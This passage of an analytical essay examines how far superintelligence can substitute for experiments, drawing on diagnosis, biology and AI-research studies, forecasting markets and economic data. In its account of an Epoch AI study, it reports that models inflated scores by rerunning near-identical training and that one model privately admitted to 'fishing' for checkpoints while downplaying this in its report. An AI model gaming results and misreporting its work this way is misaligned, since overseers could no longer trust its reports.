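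A second test of the same quality doesn't raise the doctor's accuracy above 90%. Two independent tests are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases they disagree and the doctor has to guess. Half of those guesses are right, which adds 9 percentage points and brings the total to 90%. With a third test, the doctor can go with the majority. All three tests are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in 24.3%, so the majority is right in 97.2%.

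| Independent tests | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% |

A doctor who orders the third test only when the first two disagree gets the same 97.2% accuracy with an average of 2.18 tests. Choosing the right kind of test saves far more, since about 40 tests that are each right 60% of the time are needed to match one that is right 90% of the time. These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the laboratory runs all three on one contaminated blood sample, they will all be wrong, and the second and third will add no information.

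### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Microsoft built MAI-DxO to make diagnoses step by step in this way, and published a study of the system in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the physicians could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the scores.

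| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Microsoft had announced an earlier version the year before, and *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes a test with 304 cases and a panel of 21 British and American doctors, and raises the question of whether the system was good at diagnosing rare illnesses but not common ones. The emergency cases in the new study partly answer this. MAI-DxO still did better than the physicians, but its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33.

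A simulated patient is easier to diagnose than a real one. In the 2025 version, a second AI model held the case file and released each finding only when asked. If the file had no result for a requested test, the model made up one that fitted the case. Everything arrived as text, so neither the system nor the doctors had to notice that a patient's skin looked grey or coax an answer out of someone who was embarrassed. No patient got worse while waiting for a scan. The hard cases also all came from patients with unusual conditions, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. A system that always looks for a rare disease could put them through many needless tests.

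The simulation counted the estimated cost of tests, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, but it did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

The comparison is still good evidence that reasoning matters. The physicians could order tests too, so the system's lead presumably came from choosing and interpreting them better. The comparison is weaker evidence about how much the tests themselves contributed. Measuring that would require comparing MAI-DxO's score with its score when it had only the opening description of each patient.

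### A pattern in stored DNA

Biology databases hold the DNA of vast numbers of organisms that nobody has studied closely. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that the company's models had found something new in these databases with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as an odd series of repeats in DNA.

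Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They started from over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, chose 3,500 systems for a closer look, and wrote reports on the best 20. In one of the 20, from viruses that infect bacteria, a known enzyme was next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named this system ART. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues suggest in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that earlier surveys might have missed it because an ordinary search program sorts its finds by features chosen beforehand and overlooks anything odd outside them. Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA sequence directly.

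So far this is a case of neglected data, like the elliptic-curve seeds, and a sealed system with the same databases could have done it. But the sequence did not show what ART is for. Human scientists at Anthropic tested it in the laboratory and found that when one of the viruses infects a *Staphylococcus* bacterium, the row of repeats yields many separate short pieces of RNA. The repeats therefore do something, but in mid-October nobody knew what, and nobody had shown that ART can edit genes. No later laboratory result appears to have settled either point.

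The history of CRISPR suggests how much of a discovery could come from stored data. Researchers first described its repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared the DNA between the repeats with known sequences, found that some of it matched viruses, and guessed that CRISPR protects bacteria against infection. That step needed only a database and a good idea. In 2007 an experiment with yoghurt bacteria confirmed the guess, and in 2012 biologists showed that they could aim the system at DNA of their choice. A better reasoner might have made the guess sooner, but would still have needed an experiment to test it.

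Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude found ART first. He had kept unpublished drafts and analyses in a private Claude account and told CNN that they describe "essentially the same finding". The researchers behind the objection say they had studied these structures since 2022, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggests. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, according to a New York Times story republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

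No outsider can yet compare the two bodies of work. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas pointed out to CNN that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The dispute matters less for the question of experiments, because whoever first saw the pattern in the DNA could not have seen its purpose there.

### Choosing experiments well

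Good judgment can reduce how often a system must experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt could use one specialised chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four paid experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best expert attempt on each problem was the standard.

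They compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so on average it would need about 17 hours to get as far as the experts did in 40. With only eight problems, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. GPT-4, released in 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

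The models did less well at judging whether a result was real. The strongest human attempts began by running the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In the 540 entries that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, no model invented a method with a component new to the literature, and neither did the human experts.

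Most real research also lacks the clear scores these problems had. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two of the models on four of the problems, those models' efficiency fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance.

A smaller study found less evidence of good judgment. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, propose follow-up experiments and rank them. Another program then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, to show what the models would have missed. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but picking the experiment the model proposed first may have worked as well.

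All these experiments ran on computers. A sealed system with enough chips could run them too, because training a model on stored data brings in no information from outside. In the earlier notation, D and q already determine the answer, and the experiment only computes it. Even so, Opus 5.5 had to run its experiments to find out what worked. A drug trial is harder to replace with computation, because its result depends on facts about the human body that may not be in the box.

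### A method the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a far larger budget and a harder job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the task was to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. The standard was a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, so it was close to a sealed system that could run experiments.

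On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training. Over equal training time, it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points too high. Selecting results this way can prevent an experiment from correcting a researcher's mistaken belief. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model, but mentioned them only in passing in its report.

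Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, yet neither matched its result. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several poor results. In a further test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper, and it still did not match the result. These models lacked the skill to put a known idea into practice, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

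This was one task, done by models that are no longer the newest, so it is poor evidence of what a superintelligence could do with the same budget. But it does show that a large budget for experiments doesn't by itself make up for weak judgment. The diagnosis example shows that good judgment isn't enough either when a necessary test is missing.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei treats intelligence as economists treat labour or land, and asks how much a society would gain from adding more of it. The answer depends on what else is in short supply, and Amodei lists five factors that can limit the gain.

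The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take a minimum amount of time, and often one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than is possible today. The fourth is constraints from people, including laws, the duty not to harm volunteers in a trial, and habits that are slow to change. The fifth is physical law, which nobody can break.

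The list overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's table of limits, but Amodei uses it to argue about the pace of progress. He argues that these factors will hold a powerful AI back considerably at first, but that over time the AI will find ways around most of them, for example by inventing a test on cells in a dish that replaces one on live animals. He therefore expects AI to achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, which is much faster than today but much slower than getting an answer from a box. His prediction also assumes that the AI can direct experiments over the internet.

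Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, of which researchers spend three thinking and seven waiting for experimental results. A system that thought instantly would still take seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. To finish in one year, it would also have to cut the waiting from seven years to one. Whether it could depends on how many experiments it needs, how long each one has to last, and whether calculation could replace some of them.

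### Simulation and better-chosen experiments

Simulation sometimes replaces experiments very well, as when a calculation of fluid flow replaces a wind tunnel test, and a defender of pure reasoning can argue that a superintelligence would simulate most of its experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes a structure that would take a laboratory months to measure. But AlphaFold could not have existed without the about 170,000 structures it learned from, which laboratories had measured over decades. It shows that a large store of old experiments can replace many new ones of the same kind.

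A simulation is a calculation from stored data, so the data-processing inequality applies to it. It can show what the data imply, but it cannot add a fact about the world that they leave open. In the drug example, one could simulate a hospital in which the drug kills patients and another in which doctors give it to the sickest patients, and both simulations would reproduce the records perfectly. Running either one a million times would not show which hospital was real, but it would show that a coin-toss trial can distinguish the two explanations and roughly how many patients the trial needs. Simulation is therefore often more useful for choosing an experiment than for replacing one.

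Jaffe and Sherburn tested how far prediction can replace experiment in AI research. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. They measured the error relative to how much scores had been changing from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because rerunning an experiment gives a slightly different score. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. Better predictions would let a system skip many experiments, but AI research is a favourable case for prediction, because the results follow from programs and data that a computer can hold.

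More thinking while experiments run may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep reasoning during its experiments. It began writing down numerical predictions in advance and listing the signs that would make it stop an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the margin of error includes no gain. If the estimate is right, the extra reasoning saved a little over a quarter of the computing.

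A simulator may be wrong in ways that its user can't detect using the simulator alone. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, describes an experiment in which researchers broke simulators in various ways and gave them to AI models. A couple of the most powerful models first worked out where the simulator was accurate, then relied on it less elsewhere. Older models and open-weight models did not. Checking a simulator against the real world requires real measurements, and a sealed system has only those in its stored data. It could trust a simulation of a familiar type of wing, but it couldn't be sure that the simulator still worked for a wing unlike any that engineers have tested.

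Better choices can also make real experiments smaller. Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because many drugs work only slightly. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that lowers the death rate by 15 percentage points needs about a hundredth as many patients as one that lowers it by 1.5. An AI that designed much more effective drugs would therefore need much less data to show that they work.

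The required length of a trial is harder to change. Nobody can directly observe in one year whether a drug prevents dementia over ten. Researchers can look for an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that predicts the later disease, and a better reasoner might find a better sign. But they would still have to learn whether changing the sign changes the disease. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted a higher risk of death, but some drugs that suppressed them caused deaths.

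## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Suppose that in 2028 an AI system identifies a drug that prevents dementia. A ten-year trial confirms the result in 2038, and by 2045 most people who need the drug are taking it. Three forecasters who all expect this could date the arrival of superintelligence to 2028, 2038 or 2045, depending on whether they define it as finding the answer, getting the trial done or changing what happens to patients. Their forecasts would differ by up to 17 years only because their definitions differ.

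### An oracle and a superintelligent AI

Two Metaculus questions partly separate these meanings. Both are about the number of months between the first "weak" AGI, a system that passes a fixed set of fairly modest tests, and a superintelligent system. Barnett (2020) asked about the first "superintelligent oracle" in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a user called casens (2021) asked about the first "superintelligent AI".

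In late October 2025, 240 forecasters gave a median of 22.4 months for the oracle, and 332 gave a median of 32.8 months for the superintelligent AI. The middle half of the forecast ran from 5 to 159 months for the oracle and from 9 to 135 months for the superintelligent AI. By the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median for the superintelligent AI was 28.1 months, from 357 forecasters.

To count as superintelligent on casens's question, an AI must be able to do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. That includes playing professional sports, cooking and serving food, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI may design other machines to do these things, and it has a week to learn or invent any skill it lacks, with access to the internet and ordinary resources. This definition requires the AI to act in the world, so a sealed system could not meet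 it.

Archived copies of Barnett's question leave out its criteria, so it is unclear what would count as a superintelligent oracle. The name alone doesn't show whether the system may use live data or how hard a test it would have to pass.

The difference between the two medians, about ten months, is not how long after the oracle forecasters expect the superintelligent AI. The medians come from different groups of people, and subtracting them would be wrong even for a single forecaster. Suppose someone thinks the oracle is equally likely to take 5, 22 or 100 months, and the superintelligent AI 10, 33 or 160. The medians are 22 and 33 however these times are paired, but the gap between the two events depends on which oracle time goes with which superintelligent AI time.

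| Pairing | Oracle after 5 months | Oracle after 22 months | Oracle after 100 months | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with fast | AI after 10 | AI after 33 | AI after 160 | 11 months |
| Mixed | AI after 160 | AI after 10 | AI after 33 | −12 months |

With the mixed pairing, the superintelligent AI comes before the oracle in two of the three futures. The forecaster would give the same answers to the two Metaculus questions in both cases.

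In October 2025, the upper end of the published range was 159 months for a superintelligent oracle and 135 months for a superintelligent AI. If every superintelligent AI also counted as a superintelligent oracle, the oracle could never arrive later, and a consistent forecaster would not give it a higher figure anywhere in the range. So either the two groups of forecasters have different outlooks, or some forecasters think the oracle's test is harder to pass in some way.

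The difference between the medians also changes a lot. In November 2024 it was more than twice as large, with medians of 42.2 months for casens's question and 19.7 for the oracle. The scales differ too, because Metaculus groups together all forecasts beyond 360 months for the oracle and beyond 600 for the superintelligent AI. That shouldn't affect the medians, but it would distort a comparison of averages.

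### When the clock starts

A forecast of 28 months after weak AGI gives a date only if people agree on when weak AGI arrived. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported from the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here. In November, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" AGI. Mollick used a definition limited to intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and pointed out that it leaves out most actual jobs.

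Metaculus's tests for weak AGI include holding a convincing conversation and working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. Its median forecast date for weak AGI was June 2028 in June 2026, and September 2027 in the second half of that year. The starting point for the delay that casens's question is meant to measure had therefore moved more than nine months earlier after a few months of news, a shift equal to about a third of that delay.

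Counting 28 months from Brockman's announcement gives January 2029, and counting from the Metaculus median gives January 2030. Neither date is a proper forecast. The second is ten months earlier than Metaculus's median for the first *general* AI, November 2030. A system that met casens's criteria should easily pass the tests for general AI, so general AI should arrive no later than such a system. Adding medians tends to give too early a date when some possible delays are very long, because two moderate delays in a row are less likely than one moderate and one long.

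Forecasters can disagree just as much when the definition is fixed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "Advanced AI" and experts gave 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The 90% ranges, 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for experts, overlap for more than sixty years.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can forecast elections much better than trained people, and they think the word "superintelligence" causes much of the confusion. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, two transformative technologies that they still call normal. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power, which is the ability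 to change its surroundings. A system that can draft a perfect contract has a capability, but it has power only if it can sign the contract or if the people who sign follow its draft.

People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago, but far more power because they have better tools and institutions. *AI as Normal Technology* concludes that human power comes from using tools and that AI is one more tool. On this view, a forecast of superintelligence involves two dates, one for the capability and one for the power, and the second may be decades after the first.

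*AI as Normal Technology* explains the delay by dividing the spread of a technology into stages. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of reviews by law professors, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use that tool is diffusion. In a set of slides, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by organisations. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a better model speeds up only some stages.

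Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They also report that almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The ChatGPT evidence supports both sides. People were slow to take up a capability that was a click away, but use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically, so users no longer had to select one from a menu.

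In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about society were mostly wrong, even about the direction of change, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. This is only one essay, but it suggests that someone could correctly predict when a capability will arrive and still know little about when its effects will follow.

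Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction about AI forecasters now looks weaker, since Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best systems are about level with the best people. The prediction would be hard to refute anyway, because they let the human teams use AI tools, so better AI improves both sides.

### Agents that could close the gap themselves

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the stages are slow because people carry them out, and AI agents could take over that work. A hospital that bought a scheduling program in 2015 had to wait for a company to write it, for engineers to connect it to the old records and for staff to learn it. An agent that can use a computer as a remote worker does could read the manuals, use the existing screens and write any connecting software it needed. Adopting the agent might take about as long as hiring an employee.

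New companies could go further, because a firm made up mostly of agents could get much out of AI from the start, whereas an existing firm must reorganise first. If such new firms held 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would reach half of it in a little under six years, or in about 17 months if they doubled it every three months.

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, agents also shorten the earlier stages by doing AI research. In the scenario's 2027, AI becomes better than any person at programming, then at AI research, and then reaches general superintelligence, all within months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor likewise argues that even a capable system has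 real-world power only if people and institutions choose to give it some. His example is radiology, where hospitals still want plenty of human doctors.

Each side is right about a different kind of obstacle. Agents can write missing software and train staff, but they can't shorten a ten-year trial, pass a law or make an insurer accept liability. How fast superintelligence changes things would then depend on how much of the economy is held up by obstacles that agents can't remove, and nobody has measured this. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

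Even people who expect AGI soon often forecast its effects separately. Scott Alexander estimated a 25% chance that by 2027 an AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but allowed for a further "diffusion gap" before it took those jobs. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, combined the two forecasts and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, also grants that diffusion is slow, particularly where safety matters, but says that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI may change human life.

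The dispute was still unsettled in May 2026, when *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question about it.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria.

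*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a new round of testing in November, in which none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

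Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks make models look more useful than they are. Many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people, most stick to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

A score of 82% may also be worth much less than 82% of an employee, because somebody has to find and fix the errors in the other 18%. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. If checking the model's version takes 25 minutes, and the person has to redo the work in 30% of cases, the average is 25 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes, a saving of 17 minutes. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 63 minutes, which is slower than working without the model. Errors also add up over long jobs, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

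So part of the gap between impressive answers and modest effects may be due to missing capability, though Narayanan and Kapoor can explain the gap without it. The test is small, and one employer chose the tasks and graded them by hand. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score also rose by 17 points in about a month, so this part of the gap might not last.

### Effects on the economy

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in the stock market, the gain was about 0.6%, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. These figures come from a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model and measure what people spend because of AI, so the 0.3% would be the same if the finished data centres stood idle.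 Furman left out productivity gains, saying there are signs of them but that they are "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked at productivity more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and productivity appear small so far, and the economists think a recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so the findings are of little use for judging the newest agents.

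Slow adoption is the simplest explanation for small early effects, since a tool that most firms barely use can't change total output much. Early effects are also small when AI improves only a small share of the economy. If AI cut the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy by 30%, output would rise by about 1.5%. Over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is hard to tell apart from everything else that affects growth.

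Some gains may also cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in fields such as law and science, where people compete with each other. If the lawyers on both sides of a case write twice as many motions, the court still decides only one case. Other gains, such as the value of free advice from a chatbot, aren't counted in GDP.

Small early effects are a poor guide to later ones. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that it would be clear by about 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. A productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way when he made the prediction. This precedent weakens the case for dismissing AI because of today's figures, but also the case for expecting large effects within months, since the internet's gains took years to build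 up.

The explanations differ in what they predict once models meet the standard that employers expect of people. The effects should then grow quickly if unreliable work is the main obstacle, but stay gradual if institutions are. Software is the first place to test this, because an agent can do nearly all of the work on a computer and can test the result. After using GPT-6 Astra on a large range of practical tasks, Latent Space called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". If that is right, software companies should soon produce much more with the same staff.

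### What would count as arrival

Forecasts of what follows AGI have the same weakness as the pair about oracles. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was that the world economy would first grow by 25% in a single year about 3.4 years after AGI. On another Metaculus question, the median forecast for growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, and they come from only 65 and 35 people respectively.

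Some definitions avoid the problem by including superintelligence's effects. The Manifold prediction market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires a superintelligence to appear within six months of the first AGI and to cause significant disruption in that time. But a "no" answer won't show whether the superintelligence failed to appear or appeared and changed little.

Stating the achievement and the delay separately would be more informative. The table does this for the main conceptions. Its delays are rough, untested judgments based on the obstacles described above.

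| Conception | Observation that would show it had been met | Large effects after that |
|---|---|---|
| Question in a box, taken literally | A sealed system answers every question correctly, including today's price of bread | None to expect, because no system can meet it |
| Sealed system that reasons far better than people | Without any outside information, it answers most of a long list of open questions that its stored data determine. Outsiders choose the list beforehand and check the answers | Months in mathematics, cryptography and software; ten years or more where a trial has to follow |
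| Reasoner close to the limits of information and computation | Given the same evidence as the best human teams and other AI systems, it forecasts better than all of them over thousands of questions, and no further computing improves its score | Gradual, and small wherever most of the uncertainty is irreducible |
| Oracle with live data | Organisations that consult it, chosen at random, do far better than similar ones that consult the best human experts | Several years, depending on how quickly people act on its answers |
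| Agent that acts effectively | With a remote worker's access and a fixed budget, it completes long, unfamiliar projects better than large expert organisations do | One to three years for work done on a computer; longer where laws, factories or trials set the pace |
| Power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense | Productivity grows far faster than in the past for several years, and economists can trace the increase to AI | No delay, because the effect is the observation |
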